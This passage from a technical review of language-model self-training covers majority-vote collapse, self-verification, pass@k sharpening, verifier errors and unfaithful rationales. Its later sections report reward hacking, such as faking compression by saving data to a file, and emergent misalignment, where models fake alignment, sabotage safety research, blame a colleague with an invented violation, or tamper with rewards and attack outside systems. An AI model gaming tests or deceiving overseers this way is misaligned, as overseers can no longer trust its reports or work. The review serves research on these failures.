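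Converging on its own confident answers helps a model for a while if those answers are mostly right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on majority votes among its own answers with one trained on true answers. On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, the two improved at similar rates at first. After 400 to 600 steps, the vote-trained model's accuracy peaked and then fell, while its rewards jumped. By the end, it was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal for its reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

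He et al. found the same rise and fall with five kinds of intrinsic reward. Changing the training settings affected when the collapse came but almost never prevented it, and even the most stable combination of settings failed after about 1,000 steps. The number of training problems mattered more. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, whereas runs with 512 or more consistently collapsed. In one small run, almost all 32 majority answers were wrong from the start, but the model still got better at other problems.

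That is odd if one thinks about each problem separately, since strengthening the leading answer to one question shouldn't depend on how many others there are. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the fact that all the problems share one network. In Ding's simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −, and the model's leaning on problem i is

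zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ is specific to problem i, v is a bias shared by all problems, and λ sets how strongly v affects them. Training on votes pushes each zᵢ further in the direction it already leans. At the start, half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, so their effects on v cancel out. But sampling is random, and a slight surplus of + votes moves v, which shifts every problem a little towards +. While most problems are still nearly undecided, this shift produces more + votes, and the bias grows.

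Two processes are now in a race. Each problem is settling on its own answer, and once it has settled firmly, the shared bias can't change it. But each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, while v collects the signal from all the problems. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, and the bias has more time to grow. Ding's model predicts a collapse when N exceeds roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

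where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, and G is smaller for a model that starts out more confident. Doubling the shared influence λ therefore cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter.

Simulations of the simplified model agreed with these predictions. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and putting it back caused it, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory forecast individual Transformer runs less well, ranking them by risk but underestimating how often they would collapse.

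A common wrong answer can reinforce itself by earning rewards and gaining votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and shows that checking answers with a tool can overturn the mistake. But the tool supplies a standard from outside the model, so the loop becomes a form of verifier-filtered training again.

Majority voting and IDA both work without an answer key, but they have very little else in common. In majority voting, no overseer decides how to approach a question, and the model's most common answer counts as correct. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it would be of little use for comparing two long transit plans, where hardly any two attempts would be identical.

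### When the model judges its own answers

A model can also judge which of its own answers are good. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had a model write eight solutions to each of a set of questions that came without answers. The same model then checked each solution by guessing the question from it and comparing the guess with the real question, by looking for errors of fact and logic, and by judging whether the answer was correct. It ran each of the three checks five times, and a solution entered the training data only if it passed every time.

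This raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2026 edition of the same invitational exam from 59.3% to 69.3%. Simply asking the model whether each solution was correct, also five times, raised it to 64.7%. On programming problems, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse. So the model's own judgments were useful for choosing which solutions to keep, even without information from an outside source.

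The usual explanation is that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this idea into a pair of equations. U_s is the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects after judging several. Lower values are better, and the gap between them is G = U_s − U_v. Both fall as training proceeds:

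dU_s/dt = −αE, dU_v/dt = −βE

E is a driving force that increases with G. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, meaning that answering improves faster than judging. The gap therefore shrinks, and the driving force shrinks with it. If E is roughly a linear function of G, progress slows exponentially, and the total improvement in U_s is

α / (α − β) × (G at the start − G at the end)

A model that starts with a larger gap can improve more, but the improvement always has a limit. The measured curves for several models fit this exponential shape well. However, the equations describe the model's uncertainty about its own text, and a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate, as the majority-vote experiments show. Lee and Liang don't test the limit, because they report one cycle of filtering and training for each model. They warn that this kind of training can reinforce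 systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

Some methods that appear to rely only on a model's own judgment also depend on known answers. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had one copy of a model write solutions while another criticised them. When the critic had no special training, the scores it gave rose from one revision to the next, but accuracy hardly changed. Wu and Raghunathan then trained the critic to imitate a version of itself that was given a reference solution, because mistakes are easier to find with a correct solution at hand. The share of accepted solutions that were right, the quantity in the false-positive calculation above, became three to five times as high at the same acceptance rate.

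The critic's feedback also helped train the model that writes the solutions. That model's reward depended on whether its final answer matched the known one, so the feedback helped it find good answers but did not determine which answers counted as good. A further test removed the reference solutions and had the model criticise its own work. Its accuracy without any critic at test time rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, almost as much as with the trained critic. The known answers still determined the reward, so this too is verifier-based training.

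A harder case comes from He and colleagues, who trained models to combine a set of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, with the model itself judging whether each expression did so. Its judgments became less accurate after about 200 steps, as it learned to exploit its own weaknesses as a judge, but they later recovered, and its true success rate kept rising. He and colleagues class this reward as external because checking an expression is much easier than finding one. It would be more exact to call only the standard external. Arithmetic determines whether an expression equals the target, regardless of the model's judgment, but nothing outside the model catches its mistakes in applying that standard.

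None of these arrangements is IDA either. Lee and Liang's checks come closest, since someone chose the three tests a solution should pass, and that choice affects what the model learns. But the tests are the same for every question. They don't divide a hard question into easier ones, so they give the model no way to build answers it couldn't produce in one attempt.

### Splitting a problem and checking the result

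A training loop can split problems into parts without being iterated amplification. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 splits problems this way, but the Lean kernel still determines what counts as a proof, so a different planner would change only which proofs the prover finds. In iterated amplification, the overseer's judgments provide the training signal, so replacing the overseer would change which answers count as good in training.

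The 2018 experiment on toy tasks is harder to classify. Its training procedure was IDA, because X's targets came from the overseer's decompositions. But the tasks already had right answers, and the researchers wrote an overseer that would reach them, so the experiment couldn't test whether an overseer's decomposition can supply a good definition of success where none exists.

Whether a loop has an outside standard and whether someone's way of splitting the problem guides it are separate questions, and every combination of answers occurs:

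| | An outside standard scores the results | No outside standard scores them |
|---|---|---|
| The loop splits problems into parts | Provers that use lemmas | Iterated amplification |
| The loop works on whole problems | STaR, rejection sampling, RLVR | Majority voting, self-judged training |

A training loop that lacks ground truth counts as IDA only if its training targets come from an overseer who splits questions and combines the answers. The same test applies when developers call their own method IDA, as Deep Cogito does for its language models.

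## Whether filtered self-training adds ability or sharpens it

In verifier-filtered self-training, the model writes every new training example itself, so the loop might not teach it to solve new problems. It might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. Researchers call this sharpening.

### Counting the problems within reach

The usual test compares models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. A problem with pass rate p contributes

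1 − (1 − p)^k

to the average. In practice, researchers draw n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k with a large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all. Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a test has ten problems, and the base model has a 5% pass rate on each before reinforcement learning. Training raises the pass rate to 90% on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four. Accuracy rises from 5% to 54%, but the model can now solve only six of the problems instead of all ten.

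| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 59.4% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 60.0% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but with 18 or more attempts, the base model solves more of the test.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so saying that a model "can't solve" a problem always means that it didn't solve it within some number of attempts, k. In mathematics, a large k also makes it more likely that a lucky guess will be counted as a solution.

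### The evidence for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models generally overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

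One GRPO run shows the change over time. These are the scores of a seven-billion-parameter model on competition problems that it didn't train on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model didn't always overtake the trained models. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of the trained models were still level with the base model or slightly ahead on these problems at k = 256, and all six were slightly ahead on an easier test.

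Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. The researchers read the rationales for the hardest school maths problems that each model had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound rationale for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four others.

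By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's rationales beat its own base model at every k, so a stronger teacher can supply methods that the student wasn't finding by itself.

Yue and colleagues suggest why language models differ here from AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and kept discovering new strategies. There are vastly more possible texts than Go moves, so a language model needs pre-training before it gets any reward. But its attempts then stay close to what pre-training made likely, and text far from that is usually nonsense and gets no reward.

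### Problems the base model never solved

The main counterexample is ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for thousands of steps on varied tasks. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which is periodically reset so that the model can keep changing. According to Strozzi's (2026) summary in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, pass@k rose across the whole range of k, and the trained model solved problems that the base model failed at any sampling budget.

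Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested the ProRL models again with at least 1,024 attempts at most questions and up to 16,384 at some. They recorded which questions each model solved, not just how many. For the second ProRL model, the counts were:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models solved | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model solved | 48 |
| Only the base model solved | 175 |
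| Neither solved | 793 |

So ProRL did reach some new problems, but it lost more than three times as many. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics.

Some apparent discoveries also disappeared when the models had more attempts. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. On a hard version, the first ProRL model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both reached 100%. On another colouring task and two other puzzles, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

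### How new abilities can hide in a falling total

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how pass@k can fall while a model is learning to solve new problems. In their runs, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one is right, the estimated pass rate is 1/8, and

1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1

Once a model reliably solves a problem within 256 attempts, more training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Most of standard RLVR's updates go to such problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, a seven-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

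Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO gets no signal from these problems, so they gave every wrong attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. This pushed the model away from its usual mistakes, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The model may already have been able to solve some of the training problems, since a model with a 5% pass rate on a problem fails eight times in a row 66% of the time.

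They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, though a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. A single success is weak evidence that a problem became solvable. Even if the model's pass rate hasn't changed, one success across two batches of 256 attempts has a 50% chance of landing in the second batch. Five successes would all land there only about 3% of the time.

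Whether filtered self-training adds ability seems to depend a lot on the kind of task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study, found real gains in pass@128 only when pre-training had not covered the task heavily and the reinforcement-learning problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. This would explain why Yue and colleagues, who mostly tested mathematics and code, found so little new ability, and why most of ProRL's gains were outside those two areas.

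*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a much clearer gain on a specialised task, writing formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that its starting model didn't, and failed on only one that the starting model solved. But the gap between them narrowed with more attempts, from 13.0 points at 128 to 10.6 at 256. The training objective can matter too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew 4,096 attempts at each problem in the 2025 invitational exam. A model trained with a new objective solved every problem that the base model and a GRPO-trained model solved, plus three more.

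Comparisons that allow only a few attempts are much weaker evidence about whether training added ability. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained to search for information did better with the best of two attempts than its base model did with the best of sixteen. *KARL* treats this as evidence of new ability. But the trained model in the ten-problem example also does better with two attempts than its base model does with sixteen, even though training did not enable it to solve any new problems.

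Some researchers still think filtered self-training only sharpens ability the model already has. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR without outside exploration mainly changes the probabilities of solutions the model already samples. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

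However, sharpening alone can let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) points out that a model's chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is the product of its chances of getting each step right. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. Practice on shorter problems might raise the rate per step to 95%, and then it succeeds 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it now often solves a problem that it almost never solved before. Polu and colleagues' theorem prover may be an example, since training on its own proofs let it prove inequalities that repeated searching had failed to prove.

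The two sides therefore disagree less than their main claims suggest. RLVR on familiar mathematics mostly sharpens existing ability, and after long runs the model no longer solves some problems it could solve before. On less familiar tasks, or when training targets unsolved problems, RLVR can extend the range of problems a model solves in a realistic number of attempts.

### A small test without a teacher

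Strozzi's own experiment addresses the same question for STaR-style training. The model sees two examples of a text being transformed and writes a short program that must also work on hidden examples. An interpreter runs the program and checks the results exactly. No stronger model is involved, so any new ability would have to come from the training loop itself.

The model has four billion parameters, compressed to four bits each so that training fits on one graphics card. These are the results of two rounds of self-training:

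| | Easy tasks, pass@8 | Easy tasks, pass@64 | Hard tasks, pass@8 | Hard tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Strozzi repeated the training four times, and each time the trained model scored higher at pass@8 but the earlier model scored higher at pass@64. Across the four runs, the first round of training added an average of 7.2 points to pass@8 on the easy tasks, and the second added 1.9.

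Coverage fell even though the training data became more varied. The number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05. Evidently, training a model on varied examples doesn't guarantee that it will give varied answers.

Strozzi calls this result "amplification, not compounding". Here "amplification" means sharpening and has nothing to do with Christiano's procedure.

The study is very small, with one model, one invented programming language, 200 tasks in each set and two rounds. The "base" model had also trained on this language before self-training began. Strozzi adds that the result might be specific to an exact verifier that only reinforces correct programs the model already finds.

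### Where repeated filtering leads

When models train repeatedly on their own outputs without a filter, errors build up and quality falls, which researchers call model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows that filtering can prevent this even if the verifier makes mistakes.

They first trained a small model to estimate the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. Its single best prediction was accurate to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. Among its 50 leading candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases. The candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%, so the model often generated a good answer but didn't rank it first.

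Their theorem covers a simpler problem, in which a model sorts items into two classes after training on generated labels. Let e be the share of wrong labels. The verifier keeps a right label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the trained model is perfectly accurate as long as e is below

e* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if e is above it. At e*, the verifier lets through equal numbers of right and wrong labels, so the rule is that right labels must be in the majority after filtering. A verifier that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones can cope with up to 75% wrong labels.

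This theorem assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent from one example to the next. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens over many rounds if the verifier has a consistent bias, in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their model fits a straight line, y = x·θ*, plus random noise. The verifier has its own estimate of the relationship, θ_c, and accepts generated points that lie close enough to what θ_c predicts. Filtering removes noise and can improve the model at first, but in the long run the model converges to θ_c, which the paper calls the verifier's "knowledge center".

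Suppose the true slope is 10, the verifier's slope is 10.5 and the model's slope starts at 9. The accepted points pull the model's slope up, so the model improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse as it continues towards 10.5. Someone who watched only the early rounds would see steady progress. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model approaches 10.5 but not where it ends up.

The strictness of the filter matters even when the verifier is exact. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed a similar problem in which the verifier uses the true relationship to accept answers within a chosen margin. If the margin is small compared with the random variation in the model's answers, and training updates the whole model, each round shrinks the initial error by a constant factor. But a smaller margin leaves fewer examples, and when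 training updates only some of the model's parameters, too small a margin can increase the error. Some randomness in the answers helps, because without it the verifier mostly accepts examples that the model already fits well.

### What a wrong acceptance costs

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured the effect of verifier mistakes directly. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems, along with a fixed set of reference solutions, and varied the share of its own solutions that were right. Single-attempt accuracy on new problems rose by these amounts:

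| Share of the 1,300 solutions that were right | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. The model improved even when three quarters of its solutions were wrong, without the sudden failure in Feng and colleagues' theorem. One likely reason is that a two-class problem has only one wrong answer, so all the mistakes push the model the same way, whereas programs can be wrong in many ways.

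Rejecting correct answers did much less harm. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem changed the result by only 0.03 points, as long as enough remained to fill the quota of training examples. This holds for filtering, which ignores rejected solutions, whereas GRPO counts a wrongly rejected solution as a failure and trains the model away from it.

In another experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote small video games, and a strict verifier accepted a game only if it launched without errors. After three rounds of training, the launch success rate on new types of game rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. A lenient check accepted 887 of the original model's 888 practice games, though only 73 of them launched cleanly. One round of training with the lenient check left the success rate at 8.6%, while one round with the strict verifier raised it to 13.6%.

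Coverage also rose. With 32 attempts per task, the original model produced at least one working game for 84% of the new tasks, and the trained model did so for all of them. Zhou and colleagues did not see the original model overtake the trained one within those 32 attempts, but Strozzi's trained model was also ahead of its original at 8 attempts and behind it at 64.

### Why iterated amplification has a different ceiling

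Filtered self-training is limited to answers that the model can produce in a feasible number of attempts and that the verifier accepts. IDA doesn't have to wait for the model to produce a complete answer by luck. Suppose that X almost never answers a twenty-part question correctly in one attempt, but gets each part right 99% of the time when asked about it separately. A filter would have almost nothing to keep. If the errors are independent, an overseer who asks for each part and combines them correctly gets the whole answer right 82% of the time, and X can then train on that answer. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 overcame the same limitation within a verifier-based loop by assembling proofs that its small prover couldn't find directly.

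How far IDA can improve X depends instead on whether the overseer can split the question well, whether X can answer the parts, and whether X can learn to give the combined answer directly. A low pass@k for X alone therefore doesn't show that IDA would stop improving it. Continued improvement in a verifier-based loop also doesn't show that people can decompose hard questions.

Some of the findings about filtering may still apply to IDA. A consistent bias in the overseer's method could lead X towards a wrong answer, much as in Yi and colleagues' theorem, though the theorem doesn't cover IDA because the overseer writes training targets instead of accepting or rejecting them. Sharpening could also make X less useful to the overseer. In the shortest-path task, the overseer sometimes compares two of X's suggestions for the first step, and the second doesn't help if X always suggests the same one.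 The harm from wrong training examples also supports Christiano and colleagues' 2018 decision to have the overseer return a question mark instead of guessing.

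## What a verifier leaves unjudged

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake checks only one property of an output, such as whether the final number matches the key or whether a program passes its tests. Training on the accepted outputs also teaches the model whatever else they have in common. Let F be any feature of an output, such as a method, a phrase or a trick. After filtering, its share of the training data is

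P(F | pass) = P(F) × P(pass | F) / P(pass)

A feature becomes more common if outputs that have it pass more often than average, whether or not anyone wanted the model to learn it. Suppose 2% of a model's programs use a trick that always passes the tests, and the other 98% are honest attempts, of which one in ten passes. The trick then accounts for 17% of the accepted programs. If training makes the model use the trick as often as it appeared in the last round's accepted programs, and honest attempts get no better, its share rises to 67% after the second round and 95% after the third. Honest attempts usually do get better with training, so the trick would usually spread more slowly than this. But on very hard problems, where honest attempts almost never pass, it can spread even faster.

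### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Guessing finds the right option for 20% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, and simple rules such as matching words with similar meanings raise this to about 30%. A rationale can therefore pass STaR's filter without having helped. In one example from Zelikman and colleagues, the question asks what a small dog is probably barking up after a squirrel runs home. The model's rationale is that squirrels are not small dogs, and therefore the answer is a tree. In another, Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model writes that people can wait for flights at an airport, then answers "train station", the option marked correct. This model had seen hints during training and apparently learned that the hinted option is always right, regardless of the rationale. Both answers match the key, so both would pass the filter.

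Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often right answers come with wrong reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K maths problems in several ways. Outcome-based supervision judges only the final result, and their simplest version was STaR's filter with 96 attempts per problem. Process-based supervision demonstrates or judges each step, and their simplest version was fine-tuning on human-written solutions. For each trained model, human raters read solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly and looked for the first major mistake.

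At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem. Either a majority vote or a reward model then picked one.

| Training | Picked by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Filtering by final answer | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
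| Filtering by reward model | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training led to nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers made more reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. One of its solutions includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrives at the correct number of face masks. The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The error rates were 7.9% for this model and 4.8% for the other when counting only mistakes that both raters marked, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting mistakes that either rater marked.

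The reward model in the table learned only from final answers, yet filtering with it cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. After each step of a solution, it predicted whether the final answer would be right. These predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the reward model's own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. In school mathematics, then, a developer can get something close to process-based supervision from an answer key.

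In mathematics, wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, so selecting for right answers also selects for fairly good reasoning. They warn against expecting this elsewhere, because in other tasks bad behaviour can improve the measured result. Their general rule is to supervise outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and to supervise the process otherwise. For example, a program can score a chip's layout by its area and power consumption, whereas judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Outcome labels also take much less writing, since a final answer in GSM8K is one to four tokens long and a human solution is hundreds.

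### Whether a rationale shows what drove the answer

A rationale with no wrong steps may still be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could choose an answer immediately and then write a rationale to justify it, and the filter would accept the result. They also note that writing a rationale first clearly improves answers on average, but this doesn't show that any particular rationale is faithful.

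*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes a common test in which researchers insert a cue into the prompt that sways the model's answer, then check whether the rationale mentions the cue's influence. For example, the prompt might say that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its rationale never mentions the user's opinion, the rationale has left out something that drove the answer.

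*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study that found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning on outcomes improved faithfulness only modestly, and the improvement levelled off. Another study it cites found that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although that study tested only cues about the user's opinion.

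*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) creates the problem deliberately, using arithmetic questions that include a suggested answer. Three quarters of the suggestions in training are right, so a model can reach about 75% accuracy by copying them without learning any arithmetic. Rewarding correct answers does not reward the model for saying that it copied. With four changes to the training procedure, the rationales mentioned the suggestion much more often than under ordinary reinforcement learning, and the answers depended more on the rationales. Faithfulness can therefore improve, but developers have to train for it separately.

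Another approach tests whether the rationale contains enough information to support the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a second model predicts the answer from the question and the rationale. All such tests are indirect. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) acknowledges that researchers cannot observe a model's real reasoning separately and compare it with the written reasoning.

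### Passing the tests without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the developers didn't intend. Programming offers many opportunities for it because tests check only some of what a program should do. A prover that proves a mistranslated formal statement exploits a similar gap, usually by accident. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with incomplete tests. One task was to write two programs, one to compress data and one to restore it. Training reinforced a solution that saves the original data in a file, returns a short string as the "compressed" version, and later reads the file back. This solution compresses nothing, but it passes the tests because the output is short and the data comes back intact.

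Reading the rationales catches some of this cheating. GPT-OSS-120b usually worked on the problem for a while, wrote a sentence such as "but we can cheat", and then looked for a way to do so. Kimi K2.5 also cheated, but Yudelson and Ivanov never saw it announce this. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) saw one of their models reason towards an honest solution in its rationale and then submit a cheat. This happened more often when they used a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty discourages unusual text, which might include text about cheating, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

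### How cheating can spread

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to Golechha and colleagues, the models read about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents (invented articles and blog posts used in training). They then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where these cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in tests unrelated to coding. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others "emergent misalignment".

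Yudelson and Ivanov list three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer spreads to other behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes this as the most reliable of the three remedies.

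The tests are the same with and without the inoculation prompt, and the same cheats pass them and earn the same reward. Only the description of the task differs, yet the model trained without the prompt becomes broadly misaligned and the model trained with it doesn't. What a model learns from passing therefore depends on more than the verifier's verdicts.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both the spread and the remedy with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct program would fail. Models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, while models that cheated with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. They then tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model said that it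 approved of reward hacking and defended this view in debates, but these statements were a poor guide to how later training would change it. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had neither the documents nor the prompt.

Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models and got consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment. One of their worst models misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average, and much of that came from a single test in which an AI trading assistant can get its role expanded by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a human colleague. The model did so 65% of the time. Their inoculation results were inconclusive, and a commenter on their post agreed that low misalignment rates and wide error bars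 make it hard to say much about them.

Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no wider misalignment, even when they tried to cause it by calling reward hacking terrible and evil in the training prompt. Both of their models did become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models may have learned separate tricks rather than a general disposition, but they also say their training may have been too weak.

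*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment by Anthropic. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production tasks that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model tampered with its own reward and attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. The original model never made such attacks. However, the trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, so ordinary alignment tests would probably have missed the problem.

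The evidence suggests that cheating learned on one task can spread well beyond it, though how far depends heavily on the model and the training. Ordinary training runs may carry some of this risk too. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without special prompting. Anthropic says it is fixing or removing tasks that encourage misbehaviour, but that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

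Inoculation prompting doesn't always remove misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples with an inoculation prompt. The models behaved well in standard tests, but prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they would in reinforcement learning with a verifier.

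### Questions without a verifier

A program can confirm that a transit plan stays within budget and that the timetable is possible, but it can't determine which of two plans is better. Training on a proxy such as riders' reported satisfaction would teach the model to do whatever raises the score.

Uesato and colleagues explain why training an assistant for total user satisfaction is riskier than grading mathematics. The assistant could earn more reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action separately, a later change in users' preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. Training then doesn't favour such influence, although it doesn't prevent it either.

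Tasks with a verifier can still contain value judgments, since someone had to write the answer key. Zelikman and colleagues describe some CommonsenseQA questions as fundamentally ambiguous, and call "train station" a surprising answer to the question about Billy. They also warn that if a social bias helps a model match the key, STaR will amplify it. Rationalization makes this worse, because the hint can draw out biased answers that the model wouldn't have given without it. In their first checks, the model seemed to ignore gender where it was irrelevant. But those checks looked at the explanations, and a model can choose an answer because of a bias that its explanation doesn't show.

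Christiano designed IDA for questions like the choice between transit plans. The overseer makes the value judgments openly, so another person can argue with them. A score for rider satisfaction also contains a value judgment, but the judgment is easier to overlook there.

### What the overseer supervises

STaR supervises only the outcome, whereas IDA supervises the process that produces its training targets, because the overseer chooses the subquestions and sees how the replies fit together. But in 2018 Christiano and colleagues trained X only on questions and final answers, without the overseer's steps, so the training didn't supervise how X reached its answers.

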